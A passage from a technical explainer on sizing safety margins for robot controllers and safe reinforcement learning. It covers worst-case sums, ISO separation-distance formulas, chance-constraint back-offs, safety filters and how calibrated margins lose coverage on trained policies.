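which looks like a saving of 16 cm. With the weakest brakes, however, the robot would still be moving at 0.6 m/s when it reached the wall. Even with full-strength brakes and no other errors, it would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

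The formula fails because it is meant for independent random deviations, which can be positive or negative and so partly cancel. The stopping distance and the travel during the delay occur in full on every approach, always towards the wall, so they don't cancel. The effect of a worn brake doesn't cancel either, since the brake stays weak from one approach to the next.

The root-sum-of-squares method does suit the random part of a term. Suppose the response takes 0.10 s on average and up to 0.15 s, and the position reading scatters by up to 2 cm. At 1 m/s, the two deviations are 5 cm and 2 cm, which combine to 5.4 cm instead of 7 cm, so the total margin falls from 0.51 to 0.49 m. This saves 1.6 cm but gives up the worst-case guarantee. If both figures are three standard deviations of a normal distribution, the combined deviation exceeds 5.4 cm about once in 740 approaches, or about every two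 hours for an agent that approaches a wall every ten seconds.

The third option is to simulate the whole closed loop many times, with different loads, delays and speeds, and record how far the robot travels after the trigger. This captures interactions such as the speed gained during the delay, or the extra overshoot when the motors saturate. Before training there is no policy to supply the commands, and random commands would seldom produce the worst case, so some runs must command full acceleration towards the wall until the correction acts.

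The result can be no better than the simulator. A simulator with braking set to 2 m/s² would give 0.45 m at top speed, which is 6 cm too little for the weakest brakes. For a machine as simple as the corridor robot, the sum is the better basis for the margin, and the simulation is a useful check. If the simulated robot needs more room than the sum provides, the designer has probably left out an interaction. If it never comes close to using the margin, the designer may have counted something twice.

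### Double counting and missing terms

Double counting often happens because a measurement includes more than its name suggests. Suppose an engineer drives the robot at 1 m/s, triggers the safeguard and expects the robot to stop 0.3125 m later. It stops 0.178 m beyond that point, and the engineer records the extra distance as overshoot. But the robot travelled 0.15 m of it during the response time. Adding the usual 0.15 m for response would count that distance twice, giving a total of 0.66 m and taking an unnecessary 0.15 m from each side of the corridor.

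The remedy is to mark on a timeline which part of the motion each term covers. The response term runs from the moment a correction is needed to the moment the brakes act, and the braking term runs from there to standstill. The overshoot term covers only what the backup controller does afterwards. If a test measured the whole distance from trigger to standstill, that figure replaces the first two terms.

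Missing terms are more dangerous because they make the margin too small. Besides the size of the robot's body, the total for the corridor robot leaves out at least two things that a real robot may need:

- **Errors in the speed reading.** If the sensor shows 0.4 m/s when the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, a speed-dependent margin is 6 cm too small.
- **A sloping floor.** A 2 percent slope towards the wall reduces the weakest braking from 1.6 to 1.4 m/s² and adds 4.5 cm at top speed, unless the braking tests took place on that slope.

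### The same sum in engineering standards

ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people, uses a plain sum. Its protective separation distance $S_p$ has six terms, most of which have a counterpart in the corridor:

| Term | What it covers | Corridor robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0, because walls stand still |
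| $S_r$ | The robot's movement during its reaction time | 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.3125 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0 |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | 0, if the map of the walls is exact |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |

The specification separates the terms by time, as Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, show with its integrals. If the reaction begins at $t_0$ and takes $T_r$, and braking takes $T_s$, then

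$$S_h = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h\,dt, \qquad S_r = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r} v_r\,dt, \qquad S_s = \int_{t_0+T_r}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_s\,dt,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed during the reaction and $v_s$ its speed while braking. The robot's two terms meet at $t_0+T_r$ without overlapping. The person's term spans both periods because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Designers may fix the distance at its worst-case value or recalculate it from the current speeds, the same choice as for the corridor robot.

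In their example, a robot arm moves at 2.5 m/s and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, which gives a distance of 2.92 m without $C$ and the position errors. This total is consistent with a reaction time and a stopping time of half a second each: 1.6 m for the person, 1.25 m for the robot's reaction and 0.07 m for its braking. But the braking distance is too short for the stopping time, because an arm that slowed evenly from 2.5 m/s over half a second would travel 0.63 m. Himmelsbach and colleagues took the 0.07 m from the manufacturer's data for a stop of one joint, so the stopping time and the braking distance probably describe different stops.

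The other relevant standard, ISO 13855, tells engineers how far from a dangerous machine to place a safeguard such as a light curtain. The 2024 edition uses the formula

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z,$$

which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains term by term:

- $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking.
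- $T$ is the overall response time. Engineers take the longest of ten measurements, or add the control system's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.
- $D_{DS}$ is the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it.
- $Z$ covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that lose torque.

With a response time of 0.3 s and no supplements, an approach speed of 2,000 mm/s gives a distance of 600 mm. Since this is more than 500 mm, the engineer may use 1,600 mm/s instead, which gives 480 mm, but must then round up to 500 mm.

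Unlike the corridor robot's response time, $T$ in the ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) runs from the actuation of the sensor until the machine has reached the intended reduction in risk, so it normally includes braking. An engineer who entered this $T$ as the reaction time $T_r$ in ISO/TS 15066 would count the braking twice. The 2024 standard's sum also doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

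If the machine itself moves, the 2024 edition adds a term $S_M$ for the change in the position of the hazard. Pilz gives it as

$$S_M = v_0T - \tfrac{1}{2}d\,t_m^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,t_c^2,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting speed, $d$ the deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ the possible acceleration and $t_c$ the control system's response time. For the corridor robot at its top speed, where it can't accelerate further, this gives 0.4625 m, exactly the sum of its response and braking terms. At 0.3 m/s it gives only 0.07 m, although the robot needs 0.18 m. The printed formula leaves out the product $a\,t_c\,t_m$, the extra distance that the speed gained during the response adds while the machine brakes. A designer should check this term against the full standard before relying on it.

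### A robot that watches for people

Bricher and Müller applied the sum to a robot arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. A depth camera and a neural network located the person, and the robot slowed down when the person came too close. They compared four kinds of network. To measure the latency, they flashed a light bulb, treated the flash as a person who had come too close, and timed how long the robot took to reach its reduced speed. They repeated this for five minutes with each network and kept the longest time.

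| Safeguard | Longest latency | Person's movement at 1.6 m/s | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 488 mm | 22.81 s |
| Body recognition | 370 ms | 592 mm | 24.84 s |
| Body segmentation | 559 ms | 894 mm | 25.60 s |
| Body part segmentation | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 26.98 s |
| Constant low speed, no detection | – | – | 35.08 s |

The best network reduced the cycle time by about 15 percent compared with the laser scanner. It was also the slowest, so latency alone didn't determine the cycle time. Body part segmentation located people to within 151 mm, while body recognition had errors of up to 767 mm in one direction. Occlusion also made body recognition and pose estimation less reliable, which slowed the robot at times.

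The person's movement makes up most of the sum. The robot's reaction term is only about 5 mm, because the system reads the joint positions within 3 ms. Bricher and Müller deliberately leave out the stopping term $S_s$, since their robot slows down instead of stopping. The latency lasts until the robot reaches the lower speed, so it covers the person's movement during the slowdown but not the robot's. An arm that slows evenly from 1.6 to 0.1 m/s travels 8.5 cm for every tenth of a second the slowdown takes.

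Their position errors are not worst-case bounds either, because they combine average offsets with standard deviations, and ordinary scatter can exceed that total. Bricher and Müller describe the system as a feasibility study, "not a certified or deployable safety system", and tested it with one person on one task. The latencies show how large this term can become with learned vision, but the distances are not ready for use on another robot.

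### Back-offs in chemical process control

Chemical engineers often cannot list the separate terms because a reactor's temperature depends on many uncertain quantities, so they simulate the whole closed loop. They then tighten the limit by a margin called a *back-off*, which they calculate from the spread of the results. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

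They write each limit as $g_t(x) \le 0$, where $g_t$ could be the temperature at time $t$ minus the highest allowed temperature. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation without any back-off.
2. Simulate it many times with different parameters and disturbances, and record $g_t$ in every run.
3. Calculate a first back-off for each time, $b_t^0 = Q_{1-\delta}(g_t) - \bar g_t$. Here $\bar g_t$ is the average of $g_t$, and $Q_{1-\delta}(g_t)$ is the value that only a share $\delta$ of the runs exceeds.
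4. Retrain the policy with the tighter limit $g_t + \gamma b_t^0 \le 0$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor.
5. Simulate again, count the runs that respect all limits at all times, adjust $\gamma$ and repeat.

For example, suppose the limit is 420 K. Three hours into a batch, the simulated temperature averages 412 K and exceeds 421 K in 1 percent of runs. The back-off is 9 K, so with $\gamma = 1$ the policy next trains against a limit of 411 K at that time. If the new policy's temperatures had the same spread around an average of 411 K, about 99 percent of runs would stay below 420 K. But a new policy usually has a different spread, so the procedure has to repeat.

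The last step counts a limited number of runs, so Petsagkourakis and colleagues use a lower confidence bound on the share of runs that respect the limits instead of the observed share. If all of 1,000 runs respect the limits, they can be 99 percent confident that the true share is at least 99.5 percent. They choose each new $\gamma$ with a search method that builds a statistical model of the results, and their examples needed at most 13 rounds. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler version that uses one scaling factor for all limits and finds it by repeatedly halving the search interval.

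In a simulated bioreactor with two limits, 51 percent of batches respected both without back-offs, and all 1,000 did with them. When a model trained on eight simulated batches replaced the known equations, back-offs raised the share from 24 to 97 percent, above the 95 percent target.

A harder case from the same period is the batch reactor in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, which must stay below 420 K and 800 litres. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the worst violation that would follow from each action, and added the back-off to that prediction. The back-offs cut the share of simulated batches that violated a limit from 44 percent to 9 percent, just under the target of 10 percent. The amount of product fell by 22 percent, from 680 to 532.

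Even after this loss, about one batch in eleven violated a limit, nearly always the temperature limit. This kind of back-off therefore suits a limit that a process may occasionally exceed, not a hard limit like the corridor wall. A designer could set a much lower target violation rate, but would then need many more runs to estimate it and would probably lose more product.

A back-off also includes every effect in the simulation, such as delays and overshoot, so adding the separate terms for these would count them twice. It omits effects that the simulator lacks. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, address this omission with a model that estimates its own uncertainty, built from 32 batches. They based the back-offs partly on that uncertainty and penalised the policy for entering states where it was high.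 The policy stayed within all limits in 500 runs on the model and 500 on the process, which was also simulated. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance is likely to suffer if a batch starts from conditions unlike those in training.

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed back-offs from model predictive control, where the controller plans with a model while it runs. Engineers still use them there. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a validation step to choose back-offs that give a probabilistic bound on violations. It tightens the state limits but not the command limits, because command limits usually describe what the actuators can physically do.

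A model can be wrong in just the states that the controller visits most. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) controlled the power of a simulated laser moving over steel. The peak temperature had to stay between 760 and 800 K, and a neural network predicted it five steps ahead. They compared two such networks whose average errors on recorded data were almost the same. The one trained only on smooth paths predicted a temperature 91 K too low at a sharp corner, where the laser returns to metal it has just heated.

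No margin could have covered that error, because the allowed range is only 40 K wide. Halilovic and colleagues retrained the network on the same number of simulations but included paths with many corners, which reduced the error to 1.4 K. With a calibrated margin of 13 K below the upper limit, the controller stayed under 800 K on every path they tested.

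## What a large margin costs, and how to reduce it

With a fixed margin of 0.51 m on each side, the corridor robot can use only 0.98 m of its 2 m corridor. It can't pass through a 0.9 m doorway because the two margins overlap there. Capping its speed at 0.5 m/s reduces the margin to about 0.20 m, which leaves about 1.60 m of the corridor usable and lets the robot through the doorway.

| Speed cap (m/s) | Margin (m) | Usable corridor (m) | Usable doorway (m) | Time for 10 m (s) |
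|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.98 | closed | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 40 |

These margins assume that something other than the policy, such as the motor controller, enforces the cap. Without an enforced cap, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s still needs a 0.35 m margin, because the policy could accelerate it.

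### Gradual and sudden costs

A wider margin can lengthen a route little by little. Suppose a thin partition ends exactly halfway along the straight line between a start and a goal 2 m apart. The robot has to stay a distance $m$ from the tip, so its shortest path consists of two straight lines joined by an arc. The length in metres and its rate of change are

$$L(m) = 2\sqrt{1-m^2} + 2m\arcsin m, \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = 2\arcsin m.$$

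At a margin of 0.20 m, one more centimetre lengthens the path by 4 mm. At 0.50 m, it adds about 10 mm.

If the robot loses one point of reward per metre, $2\arcsin m$ is also the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, the loss of return per unit of margin. For a small change $\Delta m$, the best achievable return $J^*$ obeys

$$J^*(m+\Delta m) \approx J^*(m) - \lambda\,\Delta m.$$

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives this interpretation of the multiplier as a price. It holds as long as the constraint stays active, meaning that the best solution still runs along the limit after the change. For larger changes, the estimate can be far off. Based on the multiplier at 0.20 m, a margin of 0.50 m should add 12 cm to the path around the partition, but it adds 22 cm.

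For cost budgets, the error is always in this direction. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that with bounded rewards the best return is a concave function of how much the designer tightens the budget. Each equal step of tightening therefore lowers the return by at least as much as the one before, and the multiplier gives a lower bound on the total loss. Their proof takes the best policies for two different budgets and shows that a third policy achieves the weighted average of both their returns and their costs. Using the multiplier this way also requires at least one policy that meets the constraints with room to spare.

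The averaging argument fails for a hard limit. A robot that keeps 0.4 m from the wall in half of its episodes and 0.5 m in the others doesn't keep a margin of 0.45 m. The best return can therefore drop suddenly as the margin grows. Suppose the only route around the doorway is 20 m longer. For any margin below 0.45 m, the robot can drive through the middle of the opening, so the margin doesn't reduce the return and the multiplier is zero. That zero doesn't show that a margin just above 0.45 m would add 20 m to the route. If there is no other route, no policy can do the task with the larger margin. A learner that adjusts its multiplier during training then keeps raising it, as happened in the building whose multiplier reached its maximum in all ten runs.

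Nobody knows the multiplier before training, but a designer can estimate how much performance a margin will sacrifice by using a path planner or a simple model of the task. The designer can plan the best route at several margins, from zero up to the intended one, to see both gradual losses and sudden ones. For the partition, six or seven margins would be enough to draw the curve. A doorway needs more closely spaced margins, because a sudden loss can fall between two of the margins tried.

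### What to check before training

The start and the goal must both lie inside the tightened region. A charging point 0.3 m from the wall is therefore unreachable with a fixed margin of 0.51 m, but reachable with one of 0.20 m.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss. Kushwaha and Biron found that Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, silently replaced the starting states they had configured for a quadrotor. About a third of episodes in the two-dimensional version and two thirds in the three-dimensional version began outside the angle limit. The three-dimensional version's figure-eight course also required speeds above the limit on 41 percent of its steps. An earlier version of their paper reported a 96.8 percent reduction in violations from this set-up, a claim they now say their corrected study doesn't support. In the new experiments, they drew every starting state from the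 central half of its allowed range and scaled the course by 0.7.

It must also be possible to satisfy all the constraints at once. In the corridor, the two margins only have to fit between the walls. The conflict is less obvious on CartPole, where the cart has to drive towards the end of the track to catch a pole that is falling that way. When Kushwaha and Biron multiplied their calibrated margins by eight, no command could satisfy the position and angle conditions at once. A designer can find such conflicts by running the filter's optimisation on a large sample of states and recording where it needs slack.

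The last check is whether the actuators can deliver the correction. Let $a_i$ be the effect of actuator $i$ on the next value of the barrier, and let its command range from $u_{\min,i}$ to $u_{\max,i}$. Kushwaha and Biron define the actuation authority as

$$A = \sum_i |a_i|\,\frac{u_{\max,i}-u_{\min,i}}{2},$$

where each actuator starts from the middle of its range. The ratio they check is $A/\rho$, and they report its median over recorded states. The calculation needs only the fitted model and the data that set the margin. At their warning level of 2, allowing for model error uses up half of this authority.

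Suppose the corridor robot uses the barrier $h = d - 0.5v$, with $d$ in metres, $v$ in m/s and the factor 0.5 in seconds. In one step of 0.05 s, its motors can change the speed by 0.1 m/s in either direction, which changes $h$ by 0.05 m. The ratio of this change to $\rho$ is 5 when $\rho = 0.01$ m. It falls to 1.7 when $\rho = 0.03$ m, so the designer should expect steps on which the brakes can't satisfy the condition.

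Kushwaha and Biron tested the ratio on two navigation tasks with the same simulated robot, which pushes itself forwards and steers by turning. In one task, the robot circled inside a square, and the ratio was 1.38. The filter needed slack on only 0.3 percent of steps, and no episodes were unsafe. In the other task, the robot ran along a narrow corridor, and the ratio was 0.91. The filter needed slack on 10.6 percent of steps, and 26 percent of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16 percent for a learner with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter. To avoid a wall, this robot has to turn before it can push away, and a filter that looks one step ahead can't plan that. Larger margins, up to eight times the calibrated one, only increased the slack.

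The ratio ranked the two tasks correctly, but it was below 2 for both, so the warning was a false alarm for the circling robot. A low ratio is a reason to look at individual states, especially those near the limit, because a median can hide them. The designer should also calculate the ratio for the heaviest load. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor could vary its thrust by only 10 percent around the level needed to hover, so 5 percent of extra weight used up half of the available correction.

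### How a restrictive filter can stop learning

A filter that corrects many actions can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose the corridor robot is so close to a wall that the filter requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². The policy can command anything from braking at 2 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s², and the filter replaces seven eighths of that range with the same braking command. All the replaced commands have the same outcome and earn the same reward, a problem known as *action aliasing*. With the barrier $h = d - 0.5v$, each extra centimetre of $\rho$ raises the required braking by 0.4 m/s², so the filter replaces another tenth of the range.

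Many learning algorithms train two networks together. The critic predicts the future reward of an action, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with higher predictions. If the critic predicts the same reward for every action, the actor has no direction in which to improve.

In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, this stopped 4 of 10 CartPole runs from learning at all. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the other runs reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55 percent of the action range to a single action. The critic's predictions in that run varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

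The remedy was to subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward that the critic learns from:

$$w\left\lVert \frac{u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}}{\Delta} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is half the width of the action range. With $w = 0.3$, a corridor robot that has to brake at 1.5 m/s² would lose 0.92 points for proposing full acceleration and only 0.02 for proposing to brake at 1 m/s². The critic can now distinguish the two proposals, although the robot does the same thing in both cases. All four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137, and the healthy runs were unaffected. The weight mattered, because with $w = 1$ one run recovered only partially.

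Training the critic on the executed actions instead of the proposed ones was less reliable. One run in ten stalled even with the penalty, and training took about six times as long.

### When a filter costs nothing

A filter doesn't have to reduce the return that a policy can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a sufficiently permissive filter costs nothing compared with the best safe policy. They start from the largest possible safe set, and call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies inside that set. Their perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties:

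$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

It always returns a safe action, and it never changes an action that is already safe. An agent that chooses freely and passes its choice through this filter can therefore execute exactly the safe actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of executing $a$ in state $s$, then

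$$\max_{a}\, Q(s,\phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

In every state of the safe set, the best value achievable with the filter therefore equals the best value achievable by a safe policy. The filter also keeps all of training safe, whatever actions the policy proposes.

The proof requires that every episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. The learning algorithm must also converge on ordinary problems of this kind, and its own requirements, such as enough exploration, must still hold with the filter in place. So the theorem, which concerns the best policy that exists, doesn't contradict the stalled CartPole runs, which failed to find such a policy.

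The penalty on corrections is also compatible with the theorem. A policy that proposes only safe actions is never penalized, and under a perfect filter it can earn the full safe return.

A margin breaks the second property whenever it makes the filter reject a safe action. The same argument then applies to the smaller set of actions that the filter still allows, so after enough training the agent earns the best return possible inside the tightened region. For the corridor robot, the part of the margin that covers real stopping distance does not lower the best possible return, because no safe policy could use that space at full speed. The part that covers possibly weak brakes does lower it if the brakes turn out to be strong.

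Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheeled car. In one task it drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy. It allowed the action if the simulated car came almost to a standstill without a collision. With this filter, the car had no violations in five runs of each task. The final return matched an unfiltered learner's on the pillar task and was clearly higher on the circle task. They suggest that the filter helped on the circle task because high speed near the wall earned the most reward, so an unfiltered learner spent much of its training crashing.

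Their other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the learner had without a filter. They chose its threshold by trying several values and comparing returns and violations, which isn't possible when the margin has to be fixed before training. Both filters kept only 2 cm from the obstacles, so we can learn little from the experiments about margins as large as half a metre.

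Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the theorem to a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected region. They trained the policy on the task reward alone, with a learned filter between it and the robot. The policy kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return and had a safety rate of 99.95 percent. The 3 percent loss is consistent with the theorem, which compares a filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with an unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues also note that a learned filter only approximates the perfect filter, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the robot they tested.

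Their design also covers states in which no action is safe, which become more common as the margin grows. They train the filter to minimise

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,[\,Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\,]_+,$$

where $Q_h$ predicts the worst future harm, $\delta$ is the margin, and $\lambda$ here is a weight that they raise during training. If an action satisfies the safety condition, the filter looks for a small correction. If none does, a large $\lambda$ makes it choose an action with nearly the lowest predicted harm. In tests with a strong push, the humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the person it had to protect.

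### What a learned margin cost a robot arm

A margin that comes from the reward also lengthens the route. The simulated arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* had to reach a goal behind two pillars whose size it could not observe. An extra reward term penalised each step within 8 cm of a pillar, and the penalty rose from zero at 8 cm to 1.5 at the surface. At 4 cm the arm lost 0.375 points per step from this term, compared with a fixed penalty of 0.05 per step, so a detour was worthwhile.

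Without the term, the arm passed 9.6 mm from the pillars on a path of 0.48 m. Two versions of the reward with the term increased the clearance to 47.9 and 45.8 mm but lengthened the path by about a fifth, to roughly 0.57 and 0.59 m. With the main version, the arm didn't reach the goal in 5.7 percent of episodes, although none of these episodes had a collision. Most of the missed goals were at the far edge of the work area, and the study didn't establish why.

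The wider gap helped when the pillars were thicker than in training. When the pillars had a radius of 5.5 cm instead of 3 cm, the arm reached its goal without a collision in 89.4 percent of episodes, compared with 9.5 percent without the term.

The study then varied the width of the zone and the weight of the penalty, with ten runs per setting:

| Zone (mm) | Weight | Clearance (mm) | Path (m) | Safe arrivals, thickest pillars |
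|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 25 | 0.52 | 53% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 37 | 0.53 | 82% |
| 80 | 1.5 | 47 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 57 | 0.60 | 84% |
| 80 | 0.75 | 25 | 0.52 | 52% |
| 80 | 3.0 | 68 | 0.76 | 54% |

Each widening of the zone made the path slightly longer. Doubling the weight had a much larger effect, because three of the ten runs never learned to reach the goal. At this setting, only 1.4 percent of episodes had a collision with the thickest pillars, so a designer who looked at collisions alone would have called it the best.

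The loss can be much larger when the limit applies to the quantity that earns the reward. Kushwaha and Biron simulated a walking robot with a speed limit. The margins that passed their safety test cut its return from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly. The back-offs reduced the batch reactor's product by 22 percent.

### Ways to shrink the margin

The terms of the corridor robot's margin show how much each improvement would reduce it. The table starts from the fixed margin of 0.51 m and changes one thing at a time.

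| Change | New margin (m) | Saving (cm) | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the speed at 0.5 m/s | 0.20 | 31 | Travel takes twice as long |
| Halve the control period to 0.025 s | 0.49 | 2.5 | The computation has to fit into a shorter step |
| Raise the damping ratio to 0.8 | 0.49 | 2.4 | The robot takes longer to reach the hold point |
| Halve the braking shortfall to 10% | 0.48 | 3.5 | Requires better brakes or evidence that they are better |
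| Halve the position error to 1 cm | 0.50 | 1.0 | Requires a better sensor |
| Let the margin vary with speed | 0.10 to 0.51 | 0 to 41 | The safeguard depends on the speed reading |

Together, the four technical improvements in the middle of the table reduce the margin to 0.42 m, which makes the doorway passable with 7 cm to spare. Capping the speed at 0.87 m/s would achieve the same but increase travel time by 15 percent. Lowering the speed is so effective because it reduces the two largest terms in the margin.

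If the 0.5 m/s cap applies only within 1 m of the doorway, the robot loses about two seconds per passage, plus a little for braking and accelerating. Something outside the policy has to enforce the cap, and the robot has to slow to 0.5 m/s before the smaller margin applies.

Overshoot and reading error matter more at low speed. They make up 24 percent of the margin at 0.5 m/s, up from 9 percent at 1 m/s. With the speed cap in place, better damping and a better position sensor would reduce the margin from 0.20 to 0.17 m. Moving the hold point further from the wall would remove the overshoot term.

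A faster control loop shortens only the wait for the next control step, which is a third of the response time, so the designer should first find out which part of the delay is longest. If the robot shares its space with people, the margin must also cover the distance a person walks during the delay, so the same saving in time reduces the margin more.

A better model can reduce the margin without changes to the machine, but only if the actuators' effects can be estimated from the data. Kushwaha and Biron first fitted quadrotor models to recordings of a trained controller whose commands had very little random variation. Only about 3 percent of the variation in the commands was independent of the state, so the fit couldn't separate the effect of the motors from that of the state. In one model, the estimated effect of one motor on vertical speed had the wrong sign. On the two-dimensional quadrotor,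 adding much more random variation to the commands brought the estimates close to their true values, and the margins also became smaller.

They also kept the poor model and recalculated the margin from the errors it made under a different policy. The margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and the authority ratio for the altitude limits fell to 0.71 in one case and 1.9 in another. A margin that covers a badly wrong model can therefore require more correction than the actuators can provide. Collecting the better data involves larger random commands, which can be dangerous, so the corridor robot should collect it in an open hall too.

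A margin that varies with the state saves the most space if it depends on the speed towards each wall instead of the total speed. A robot that drives straight through the middle of the doorway at 1 m/s has no speed towards either doorpost as it passes between them. It has 0.45 m on each side and needs only 0.10 m, to allow for a sudden command to swerve. It also has enough distance to the posts throughout the approach, so the margin doesn't block the doorway even at full speed. This calculation assumes that the robot's sideways acceleration is at most 2 m/s² and that it can brake sideways at 1.6 m/s² or more. A robot that turns on the spot or slides may not satisfy these assumptions, so the designer would have to measure its sideways motion before using the smaller margin.

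## Testing the margin on the trained policy

Suppose engineers record the corridor robot while a simple controller always brakes in proportion to the speed, with the command $a = -2v$. With steps of 0.05 s, the robot's real speed one step later is $v' = v + 0.05a$, so in the recording the speed falls by 10 percent per step. The formula $v' = 0.8v - 0.05a$ predicts the same fall, even though it wrongly implies that braking makes the robot faster than it would be without braking. Its error on the recording is zero, so a margin calibrated there would also be zero. But if a trained policy accelerates at 2 m/s² from 0.5 m/s, the real speed rises to 0.6 m/s, while the wrong formula predicts 0.3 m/s.

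A policy trained with reinforcement learning is likely to take different actions from the recorded ones, since it is trained to find better ones. A margin that was right for the data can therefore be too small for the trained policy.

### How far coverage fell

Kushwaha and Biron measured this effect in simulation. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which adds features to the state so that a linear formula can predict the next step. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, which keeps the filter's optimisation problem small. They tested the filter on CartPole, quadrotors that move in two or three dimensions, and two walking or running robots with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah. They also tested it on the two navigation tasks they had used to check actuation authority.

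They set each margin to cover 95 percent of the model's errors on held-out recordings, so coverage should have been 0.95. On new episodes of the policy that had collected the data, it was 0.94 to 0.96. On the trained policies it was much lower:

| Task | Median coverage, little random variation in the data | Median coverage, more random variation | Lowest coverage, little random variation | Lowest coverage, more random variation |
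|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, holding position | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Quadrotor 2D, following a path | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Quadrotor 3D, holding position | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Quadrotor 3D, following a path | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Coverage was lower for policies whose actions were further from those of the collection policy in the same states. For the quadrotors that had to hold their position, the rank correlation between this distance and coverage was −0.90 in two dimensions and −0.80 in three.

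As in the corridor example, the cause was too little independent variation in the recorded commands. In the quadrotor model that gave one motor's effect the wrong sign, the estimates for the four motors were off by +37, +352, +92 and −238 percent. Held-out recordings from the same policy could not reveal these errors because they had the same lack of variation.

### Repairing the model instead of the margin

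Engineers call deliberate variation in the commands *excitation*. Kushwaha and Biron increased it by raising the standard deviation of the random part of the commands from 0.02–0.05 to 0.3, in units scaled to the action range. Median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 0.88 and 0.96. With two further sets of recordings, the medians were between 0.88 and 0.99, so the improvement was not specific to one data set.

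The repair was incomplete. One two-dimensional quadrotor policy still had a coverage of only 0.18, and the worst cases were policies that pushed the actuators to their limits. Walker and HalfCheetah stayed well below the target, probably because the model's features could not represent the robot's contact with the ground, which more data of the same kind would not fix.

Strong excitation also produces some erratic episodes. In one, the quadrotor's heading passed from just under 180 degrees to just above −180 degrees, which the software recorded as a jump of 6.15 radians in a single step. This one transition distorted the whole fit, and treating the heading as a continuous angle corrected the problem.

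Recalculating the margin around the poor model also restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger, and the actuators had too little authority to meet them. In the corridor example, the wrong formula's prediction of the next speed can be off by 0.3 m/s, while the motors can change the speed by only 0.1 m/s per step in either direction. Covering that error would require three times the correction that the robot can deliver.

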